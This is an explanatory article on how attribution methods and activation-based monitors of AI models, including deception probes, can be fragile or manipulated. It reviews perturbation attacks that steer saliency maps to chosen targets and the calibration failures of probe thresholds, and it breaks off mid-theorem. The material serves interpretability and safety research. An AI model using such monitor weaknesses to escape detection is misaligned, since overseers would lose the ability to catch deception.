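# How explanations of AI models, and monitors that read their internals, can be misled

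## What do explanations and internal monitors tell us about a model?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose the training data and the procedure that adjusts the weights, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Researchers in this field produce explanations, which are statements, scores or pictures meant to show why a model produced a given output. The usual explanation for an image classifier is a saliency map, a heatmap that scores each pixel's importance to the output. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, researchers have also built internal monitors, which flag behaviour by reading the numbers inside the model instead of the text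 it writes.

An explanation of a network's output can change completely while the output stays the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) first showed this for saliency maps, and later work found related weaknesses in internal monitors. Developers would like to use such tools to learn whether a model is deceptive, meaning that it knowingly gives false impressions, including about its own goals. How far they can trust a reassuring result depends on what the tools compute.

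### Scores and gradients

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour channel of each pixel. It returns a score $S_c(x)$ for every category $c$ and predicts the category with the highest score. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Explanation methods mostly work with the raw scores, because the probability of "dog" can rise without any change in the score for "dog" if the scores of all the other categories fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

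The gradient of a score $S_c$ with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one per input number. The entry $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes as $x_i$ increases slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network gives the whole list, so the gradient is quick to compute.

The case for treating the gradient as an explanation starts with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The size of each weight is a fair measure of how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear overall, but a linear model approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that local model are the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues therefore took the absolute value of each weight in the gradient, kept the largest across the colour channels at each pixel, and drew the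 result as a picture.

Saliency maps carry some information about where objects are in an image. One network was trained only on category labels, not object positions. Boxes drawn around objects using its saliency maps had a 46.4% error rate in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object positions. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", but a large gradient alone doesn't establish that.

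### Dividing the credit

Most users want to know how much of the score each part of the input accounts for, and a slope can get this badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$, the gradient is 0, even though the output of 1 is due entirely to $x$, the only input.

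An attribution method divides credit for an output among the input's features, and a saliency map is its result for an image. The plain gradient is the simplest method. The next simplest, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In the example it gives $2 \times 0 = 0$, which is no improvement on the plain gradient.

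Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the result is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which is correct. In general, the credits add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. However, the credits depend on which baseline somebody picks. With a black baseline, every black pixel in the picture gets exactly zero credit, whatever part it played in the score.

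Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron $k$ splits its share $R_k$ among the neurons feeding it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

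where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. The total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. Bach and colleagues stress that this conservation rule does not pin down a unique answer, and they construct a division of credit that obeys it and makes little sense. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that in networks built from straight-line pieces, with certain constant terms included, the basic version of LRP is just gradient times input again. Their own alternative, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's output with its value on a reference input and divides up the difference.

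Two other popular methods query the network on altered inputs without examining its internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of them, LIME, which makes many copies of the input with some words deleted or some patches of the image greyed out, and records the model's output on each. LIME then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weights are the explanation, and for a model that diagnoses flu, they might show that "sneeze" and "headache" count in favour of the diagnosis and "no fatigue" counts against it.

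SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a formula from game theory for sharing winnings among players. Let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the set $S$. With $M$ features in all, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

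This is the average change in the expected output when we add feature $i$, taken over every order in which the features could be added. The credits plus the expected output when no feature is known add up to the model's actual output. Because the number of sets doubles with each added feature, practical versions estimate the sum from samples.

These methods can disagree even when none of them contains a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which start at a baseline of 0 and rise to 1 and 3. They concede that preferring one method's answer here is "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path. The game-theoretic formula gives each input half, because neither can raise the output alone. Proving that a method is the only one with certain good properties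 helps less than it seems to, because people can still disagree about which properties to require. Critics found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, though *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) has since given four sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem holds only after one has chosen how to represent a missing feature.

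Attributions can still be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed, as the accuracy figure alone could not, that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

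### Activations, probes and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network computes something from these lists and adds the result back in. A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses $h$ for a token's list at any layer, which equals the token's starting representation plus everything the layers so far have added.

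A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from $h$. The linear kind computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold $t$:

$$w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d + b > t$$

A researcher builds a probe for falsehood by running the model on statements labelled true or false, saving the activations, and using a standard fitting procedure to find the weights that best separate the two groups. This does not change the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea to study what each layer contributes, and found that the categories became steadily easier to separate with depth. Researchers have since trained probes for many other properties, including deception.

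A successful probe shows that information about a property is present in the activations. Barez and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing and ignored by later layers. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by removing it and checking whether the output changes. But an unchanged output doesn't prove that the information was unused, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

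Someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such decision. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so an SAE looks for better units. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites $h$ as a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

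Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the entries of $z$, $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. Each position in $z$ is a feature, initially without a name. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), researchers name features by collecting the texts on which each is most active, or by changing a feature and observing the effect on the model. If they use only the first method, the name is a guess based on examples.

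*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, describes an "ambitious dream": a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviours such as deception. The everyday use of internal monitors is more modest, such as watching a chatbot for misuse. Most systems that do this are text monitors, in which a second language model reads the conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes for Google's models, notes that text monitors can add significant delay and computation. A probe reuses numbers the model has already computed and can score every token as it appears. It can therefore raise an alarm while a harmful answer is still being written, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out.

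### How good is a monitor?

A detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. Suppose a probe scores four deceptive replies at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five honest ones at 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive reply scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest reply, so the probe's AUROC is 85%.

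An alarm also needs a threshold. At 0.55, the probe catches three of the four deceptive replies and wrongly flags one of the five honest ones, a false positive rate of 20%. At 0.75, it flags no honest replies but catches only two deceptive ones. The AUROC is 85% in both cases because it measures how well the probe ranks deceptive replies above honest ones, which does not depend on the threshold.

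In a working product the false positive rate often matters more. If a hundred out of a million conversations are deceptive, a monitor that catches ninety of them with a false positive rate of 1% will also flag about ten thousand innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* points out that a commercial service that blocks too many conversations is unusable.

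A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every positive case at a fixed threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested activation monitors on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One monitor had an AUROC of 92.2% but caught none of the 38 positive cases at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms. This can happen if, for example, every positive case scores 0.8, while 92 of 100 negative cases score lower and eight score higher. The AUROC is then 92%, but any threshold that flags only five negative cases is above 0.8 and misses every positive case. Gao had required at least 40 positive cases, and so classed the result as resting on too little data. But the thresholds were also off, since those meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone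 Updates* (2026) found that even harmless model updates shifted the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold, while the AUROC hardly changed.

### Two functions of one network

Saliency maps and internal monitors both measure something other than the model's output. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, write the network's output as $g(x)$ and the explanation as a second function, $h(x)$. Both depend on the same network and input, but the value of $g$ does not determine the value of $h$. Two images can receive identical scores even though the slope of $g$ differs between them. Similarly, two prompts can lead a language model to the same reply through different activations, and a probe may flag only one of them.

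Monitor readings are less closely tied to a model's outputs than gradients are. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still differ internally. Their gradients will match, because a gradient depends only on how the output varies with the input. But their activations may differ, so a probe fitted to one network may be meaningless on the other. This independence from the output is also why internal monitors are useful, since a monitor would be redundant if the model's text already determined its reading.

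Fragility is one of three complaints about explanations that are often confused. An explanation is *fragile* if a small change alters it greatly but leaves the model's output nearly the same. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine two tissue images that look identical and that a classifier correctly labels malignant, but whose saliency maps highlight different regions. A doctor using the maps to choose where to take a biopsy would have reason to worry, even if nobody had tampered with anything.

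An explanation is *manipulable* if someone can steer it to a result of their choice. Dombrowski and colleagues altered a photograph in a way that a viewer would hardly notice and that left the network's output approximately the same. The alteration made the saliency map closely resemble a target they had chosen, a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

Finally, an explanation is *unfaithful* if it does not match the computation that produced the output. For the one-input function from earlier, the gradient at $x = 2$ gives no credit to the only input. The gradient is not fragile there, because it stays at 0 for every value above 1, so repeating the measurement on slightly different inputs would only make the wrong answer look reliable. At the bend, the gradient is fragile. Between $x = 0.99$ and $x = 1.01$ it drops from 1 to 0, while the output barely changes, from 0.99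 to 1. Both gradient values are correct slopes, but whether they are faithful depends on whether they are presented as slopes or as shares of credit.

Barez and colleagues test stability and faithfulness separately. To test stability, researchers repeat the analysis with different random starting points or paraphrased inputs and check whether the results agree. To test faithfulness, they intervene on the parts of the model that received high scores and check whether the behaviour changes as much as the scores imply. A probe can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, a probe trained to recognise parts of speech may instead be tracking how common each word is, and its accuracy will be high as long as the two are correlated.

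## Can an invisible change to an image change its explanation but not its prediction?

Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small to see can make an image classifier predict the wrong category. In a paper released in 2017 and published in 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that such a change can instead alter the explanation and leave the predicted category the same. This worked on every explanation method they tried. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues made the explanation match a target they had picked in advance. Later tests have found the same weakness in newer image models, although some of the papers' conclusions are stronger than their evidence. For text, whether researchers find this weakness depends heavily on how they measure a change in an explanation.

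### Disturbing a saliency map

Ghorbani and colleagues set the task as an optimisation problem. Given a fixed network, an image $x$ and a method that returns a list of importance scores $I(x)$, they looked for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x)$$

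$D$ measures how far apart two explanations are. The first condition limits the change in any colour value to $\epsilon$, and the second keeps the predicted category the same. Many of their results use $\epsilon = 8$, a change that is hard to notice on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255. They also divided each image's scores by their total, so that scaling all the scores in a map by the same factor didn't count as changing the map.

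They tested SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, on 512 photographs drawn at random from those it classified correctly in the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The attribution methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. As a baseline, they added random noise that moved each pixel up or down by the maximum allowed amount. They compared this with two deliberate changes. One lowered the importance of the pixels that had scored highest, and the other moved the map's centre of mass, the average position of the importance scores, as far as possible.

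They measured the damage in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares the full ordering of the pixels from most to least important. It is 1 if the orderings match, around 0 if they have nothing to do with each other, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are $n$ pixels and pixel $i$ moves $d_i$ places, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The other measure, top-1000 overlap, is the share of the 1,000 most important pixels that remain in the top 1,000 after the change.

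These measures can disagree completely. An ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 has about 50,000 pixels. If the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels trade places with the next 1,000, the overlap falls to 0%, but the rank correlation is still 0.9999. A viewer may hardly see a difference if the two groups lie side by side in the picture. But rank correlation can also be too high. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), which tested ways of training more stable networks, found that it often overstated the similarity people saw between explanations for photographs of traffic signs and flowers.

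At a limit of 8, random noise alone reduced the average overlap between the original and noisy images' top 1,000 pixels to less than 30% for all three methods. Two unrelated maps would share about 2%, so the noisy maps still had something in common with the originals. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that noise disturbed only local patches and largely preserved the maps' overall shape. The noise result should therefore worry someone who interprets individual pixels more than someone who wants to know which object the map highlights.

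The deliberate changes did far more damage on both measures. The predicted category never changed, and the network's confidence in it barely changed. Moving the centre of mass made the most visible difference, though it scored about the same as lowering the top pixels. Another version was designed to move importance into a chosen region. In a photograph that the network correctly classified as a trailer truck, it made all three methods highlight a cloud above the truck. The paper gives examples of this version but no averages, because each image needs its own target region.

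Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods, though it was still fragile. Explanations were harder to change for CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide, than for ImageNet photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues expected this because their mathematical analysis links fragility to the number of inputs.

### Explanations that point to training examples

Some methods explain a prediction using the training images that most influenced it, instead of pixels. To find these images, an influence function estimates how much the network's error on a test image would change if a particular training image had counted for more or less in training.

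Ghorbani and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network called Inception v3 on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers. It classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly. They then altered 200 test images, changing each pixel value by at most 8. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the new influence scores were essentially uncorrelated with the old ones. In one case, the network correctly classified a sunflower, and the most influential training images showed sunflowers and yellow petals. After the change, the most influential images showed pink and red roses, yet the network was even more confident that the picture was of a sunflower.

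Noise did much less harm here, lowering the rank correlation only to 0.8 at a limit of about 10, so the large changes in influence came from a deliberate search. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) also describes this kind of explanation as fragile in deep networks, but it studies shifts in the training data instead of changes to a test image. Using the ordinary measure of distance, its analysis could not guarantee the relative ranking of any pair of training examples, but this does not show that the rankings do change.

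### Choosing the map

A person who wants to mislead somebody would rather pick the explanation than scramble it. Dombrowski and colleagues chose a target map $h^t$ and searched for an altered image $x'$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the explanation $h(x')$ is close to the target. The second is small when the network's output $g(x')$ is close to its output for the original image, and the number $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Keeping the output close is stricter than keeping only the predicted label the same, because the output includes the scores for all the categories. Neither term limits the change to the image, so the researchers checked afterwards, with three similarity measures and by eye, that the altered images looked almost the same as the originals.

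They tested six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Pattern attribution multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from data before making the backward pass.

For each method, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs and tested them on the classifier VGG-16. In each run, they picked two photographs at random and altered one so that its explanation would match the other's. A photograph of a dog, for example, ended up with the saliency map of a cat. The maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. No classification changed, and the median change in the full list of output probabilities was around 0.001. They got similar results for the gradient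 method on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and also succeeded with layer-wise relevance propagation on CIFAR-10.

This is stronger evidence than a low overlap score, because random noise might displace most of the top 1,000 pixels but will not produce a map that looks like a cat. Integrated gradients was relatively robust, but this gave limited protection, since a search aimed at a specific map succeeded against it too.

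Both experiments relied on access to the network's internals, which an outsider may not have. They also covered a limited set of methods. Neither tested Grad-CAM, another popular heatmap method, although the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites both papers for a general result that includes it.

### Is the map wrong, or is the network fragile?

Ghorbani and colleagues caution that the gradient maps for the original and altered images can both be correct, even when they differ greatly. A gradient map measures how the score responds to tiny changes at one particular input, and the altered image is a different input. If both maps are correct, they differ because the network itself responds differently to two nearly identical images.

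This is a good defence of the method for a researcher studying the network. An abrupt change in the map reveals something about the network, which a method that gave both images the same map would hide. The defence doesn't help the doctor in the biopsy example much, because the doctor expects the map to hold for the tissue, not just for one photograph of it, and a second photograph will never have exactly the same pixel values. If somebody has tampered with the image, even an accurate map of it will send the doctor to the wrong place, and the unchanged diagnosis will give no warning.

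The defence is also clearest for the plain gradient, because the slope at a given point has one correct value, whereas the credits from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT depend on the choice of baseline.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, turn the caveat into a criticism of how researchers test explanations. They argue that a pair of images should count as similar only if the network also gives them similar scores, because otherwise the test measures the network's weakness and blames the explanation method. Their definition limits both the distance between the images and the difference in the score for the predicted category:

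$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \le \rho \quad \text{and} \quad |F_y(x') - F_y(x)| \le \delta$$

They trained a good and a bad classifier on each of three image collections: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. On CIFAR-10, the good classifier was 83.9% accurate and the bad one 56.9%. Under an existing stability measure, integrated gradients ranked last among the methods on the good CIFAR-10 classifier but fourth on the bad one. Under their own measure, which uses a second neural network to generate the similar images, the methods ranked in the same order for both classifiers.

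A consistent ranking helps anyone choosing between methods. However, Kiourti and colleagues deliberately set a high limit $\delta$ on the score difference, so in practice their test images mostly just had to keep the same label. The argument also does little to weaken the findings of Dombrowski and colleagues, whose altered images kept nearly the same outputs but received very different maps.

The tests differ on which method is most stable. Integrated gradients did best for Ghorbani and colleagues but poorly for Kiourti and colleagues, who measured the distance between the lists of scores instead of comparing ranks. Kiourti and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing random sets of pixels and checking how closely each set's total credit tracked the change in the network's score. Integrated gradients did well on this test. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies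 of an image, did worst, though it was the second most stable method. A user who picked a method for its stability alone could end up with a less faithful one.

### Newer image models

SqueezeNet and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) compared the two types using ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a transformer. They mixed faint details from one photograph into another, which required only the model's predictions and explanations, not its weights. They tested saliency maps, integrated gradients and a version of DeepLIFT based on SHAP, with random noise for comparison.

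The percentages for saliency maps are the total change in the scores divided by the original total, so they can exceed 100%. At one moderate setting, ResNet-18's saliency maps changed by 61%, but noise alone changed them by 52%. The transformer's maps changed by 75%, compared with 41% for noise alone. On average, confidence changed by 2.5 percentage points for ResNet-18 and 1.8 for the transformer. The transformer's explanations were therefore easier to disturb, even though its predictions were steadier.

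For ResNet-18, a deliberate change altered the map little more than noise did, and at some of the gentlest settings noise altered it more. The percentage also doesn't show whether the map moved to a different object. So Pesce and colleagues give good evidence that explanations of a vision transformer are fragile, but they do not show that someone can choose what the map highlights.

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. The explanation is a heatmap that scores each patch of an image by its similarity to a word. They tried to move the heatmap to a target they chose, for example from a bench to the ground, while the model still predicted "bench". They conclude that explanations "can be arbitrarily manipulated".

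Their results support a milder claim. They measured overlap by dividing the number of patches in the top group both before and after the change by the number in it at either time. The overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, so roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches stayed the same. On Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, it was 0.73 to 0.87, which corresponds to 84% to 93%. They report no comparison with random noise. When they left out the part of the search that targets the explanation, the heatmap moved slightly more by their own measure, although they describe the opposite in the text.

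It is also hard to judge how well the predictions held. On ImageNet, no probability changed by more than 0.004. But on two other photographs, Babadi and Karimipour found that ordinary attacks that did flip the prediction changed the probabilities by as little as 0.0014, so a small change in probability is weak evidence of an unchanged prediction in this set-up. CLIP's heatmaps do appear sensitive to small changes to the image, but the evidence that they can be steered is much weaker than for VGG-16.

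### Explanations of text

Readers can see any change to a text, whereas they may not notice a slightly brighter pixel in an image. Researchers therefore look for changes that keep the text's meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, tested such changes on LIME explanations of DistilBERT, a small language model that they used to classify tweets and descriptions of medical symptoms. They counted an attempt as a success if the predicted category stayed the same and the similarity between the old and new explanations fell to a set threshold. They repeated the experiment with nine measures of similarity.

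The choice of measure could turn almost total failure into almost total success. In one example, the word "vomit" became "puked" in a description of symptoms. LIME had ranked "vomit" third in importance, and it now ranked "puked" third. A person would call that the same explanation, but a measure that only accepts identical words counts it as a change. When Burger and colleagues gave credit for synonyms, many of the successes disappeared. These are the results for the symptom descriptions at a threshold of 50% similarity:

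| How the measure compares two ranked lists of words | Success rate | Success rate with credit for synonyms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same word in the same position (Kendall) | 100% | 96% |
| Share of words in common (Jaccard) | 98% | 8% |
| Distance each word moves (Spearman's footrule) | 92% | 0% |
| Overlap, with most weight on the first few words (rank-biased overlap, 0.5) | 24% | 24% |
| Overlap, with weight spread further down the list (rank-biased overlap, 0.9) | 8% | 0% |

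The near-perfect success rate in the first row is misleading for a different reason. LIME works from random samples, so its ranking varies somewhat even when the text stays the same, and this measure counts every small reordering. The 24% in the fourth row is better evidence of real fragility, because that measure gives most weight to the words a user would read first and does not depend on treating synonyms as different. The altered texts did not always remain natural. At the strictest threshold, one patient's description included the phrase "they don't appears to aiding much", which a reader would notice, unlike the changes to the photographs.

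Two studies from 2026 tested ordinary changes in wording, without searching for harmful ones. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* paraphrased movie reviews for BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives. A score for the consistency of BERT's SHAP explanations fell by about 10% to 14%.

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) included much larger models, of the kind behind chatbots. Their explanations flipped in 14.9% of cases for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and in 8.3% for one with 70 billion. Swapping in synonyms and translating the text into another language and back flipped only about 2%. Deleting words flipped 20%, and 83% for encoder models, the group that includes BERT, but deleting a word can change what a text means, in which case the explanation should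 change too. The 2% figure is therefore the closest match to the image experiments, where random noise did much more damage to the top pixels of a saliency map. However, it measures everyday stability, and a search for the most disruptive wording could produce a much higher rate.

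## Why can the explanation change when the prediction does not?

Keeping a network's score fixed constrains only one number, so the many numbers in its gradient can still change a lot. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed this using second derivatives, while Dombrowski and colleagues used the geometry of inputs that receive equal scores. Together, these analyses explain well why gradient maps are fragile, but they cover other attribution methods less well.

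### How fast the slopes change

Let $g(x)$ be the score of the predicted category and $\delta$ a small change to the image. To a first approximation, the score and its gradient change by

$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) \approx \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta, \qquad \nabla g(x+\delta) - \nabla g(x) \approx H\delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij} = \partial^2 g/\partial x_i \partial x_j$ is the rate at which the slope for input $i$ changes as input $j$ increases.

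To this approximation, the score stays the same if $\delta$ is at right angles to the gradient. This is only one condition on the 150,528 numbers that make up a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Keeping the scores of all 1,000 ImageNet categories fixed would impose 1,000 conditions, which still leaves more than 149,000 independent directions in which to change the image. Moving in any of these directions changes the gradient if $H\delta$ is not zero.

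In a linear model, the slopes are the same everywhere, so the Hessian $H$ is zero and the gradient explanation cannot change. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) describes the gradient as a completely faithful explanation of such a model. For other models, the paper shows that if the size of the Hessian stays below $L$ within a distance $r$ of the image, changing the image by up to $r$ changes the gradient by at most $Lr$.

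### One unit and many inputs

The simplest model whose gradient can change is a single unit, which adds up the weighted inputs and applies a curved function $\sigma$ to the total:

$$g(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)$$

Its gradient is $\sigma'(w \cdot x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $\sigma''(w \cdot x)\,w w^\top$. Dividing the change in each input's slope by the slope itself gives the relative change:

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla g)_i} = \frac{\sigma''(w \cdot x)}{\sigma'(w \cdot x)}\; w \cdot \delta$$

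Suppose no input may change by more than $\epsilon$. The largest effect comes from raising every input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Then $w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so the relative change grows with the sum of the absolute weights.

That sum can be large even if the weights are small. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the weight vector has a fixed length, which is roughly true of networks whose training penalises large weights. If the length is 1 and all $d$ weights are equal, each weight is $1/\sqrt{d}$ and their sum is $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 388 for one of 224 by 224. If $\sigma''/\sigma' = 1$ and every input changes by 0.001, the slopes change by about 5.5% for the small image and 39% for the large one. The input changes add up because they all change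 the total in the same direction. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that high dimensionality also helps explain why small changes can alter a network's predictions.

However, the model can't explain the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues. In the model, the relative change is the same for every input, so all the importance scores grow or shrink by the same factor. Ghorbani and colleagues did not count such scaling as a change, so by their measures the map would stay the same. The same $\delta$ also changes the score most effectively, whereas the prediction did not change in the experiments.

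### Adding more units

Both problems go away in a network with several units, which adds up their outputs with weights $v_j$:

$$g(x) = \sum_j v_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x), \qquad \nabla g(x) = \sum_j v_j\, \sigma'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j$$

The gradient is now a mixture of the units' weight patterns $w_j$, and each pattern's share depends on how steep its unit is at that image. Changing the image can make one unit steeper and another less steep, which alters the mixture and therefore the relative importance of the inputs. The score can stay constant if the changes in the units' outputs cancel.

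Ghorbani and colleagues analysed the case in which the weight patterns are at right angles to each other. The direction that changes the gradient most is then the pattern of a single unit, while the direction that changes the score most is a mixture of all the patterns. They also measured the angle between the two directions in a trained network for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and describe the directions as orthogonal. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always within three degrees of a right angle, so this result is not very surprising. It still means that someone can disturb the explanation without pushing the image towards another category.

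The number of units also affects how the gradient can be steered. To first order, $H\delta$ is a combination of the patterns $w_j$, so with a single unit the gradient can move only along one line. With thousands of units it can move in many more directions, although some of these movements may require a large change to the image.

### Surfaces of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues held the model's output constant from the start of their analysis. Inputs with the same score form a surface, much as places at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. A walker who follows a contour stays at the same height, but the uphill direction changes, though only where the contour bends.

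Only the gradient's direction matters for the relative importance of the inputs, so Dombrowski and colleagues divide the gradient by its length:

$$n(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x)}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert}$$

The surface's curvature is the rate at which $n$ turns as the input moves along the surface. With $d$ inputs, the surface has $d-1$ dimensions and can bend by different amounts in different directions. Its $d-1$ principal curvatures, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{d-1}$, describe this bending.

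The geometric account uses the same second derivatives as the earlier one. For a step of unit length $u$ along the surface, the curvature is, apart from its sign,

$$\frac{u^\top H u}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert}$$

Dombrowski and colleagues derive this ratio in their proof, and Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) derive it in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* for the surfaces that separate one predicted category from another. The ratio can be large because the slopes change quickly or because the gradient is short, since a small sideways change is enough to make a short gradient point in a different direction.

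The ratio also shows what was wrong with the one-unit model. The model's score depends only on $w \cdot x$, so its surfaces of equal output are flat. Its Hessian can be large, but it has no effect along these surfaces, so the direction of the gradient never changes.

### A limit on how far the gradient can turn

The main theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues limits the change in a normalised gradient map between two inputs with equal scores. It has three conditions:

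- The network uses softplus, a smooth version of ReLU with the formula $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$. The larger $\beta$ is, the more closely softplus resembles ReLU.
- The inputs $p$ and $p_0$ lie on the same surface of equal output, less than a distance $\epsilon$ apart, and the piece of surface within that distance of $p$ is connected.
- The length of the gradient never falls below some positive number $m$ on that piece.

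Under these conditions,

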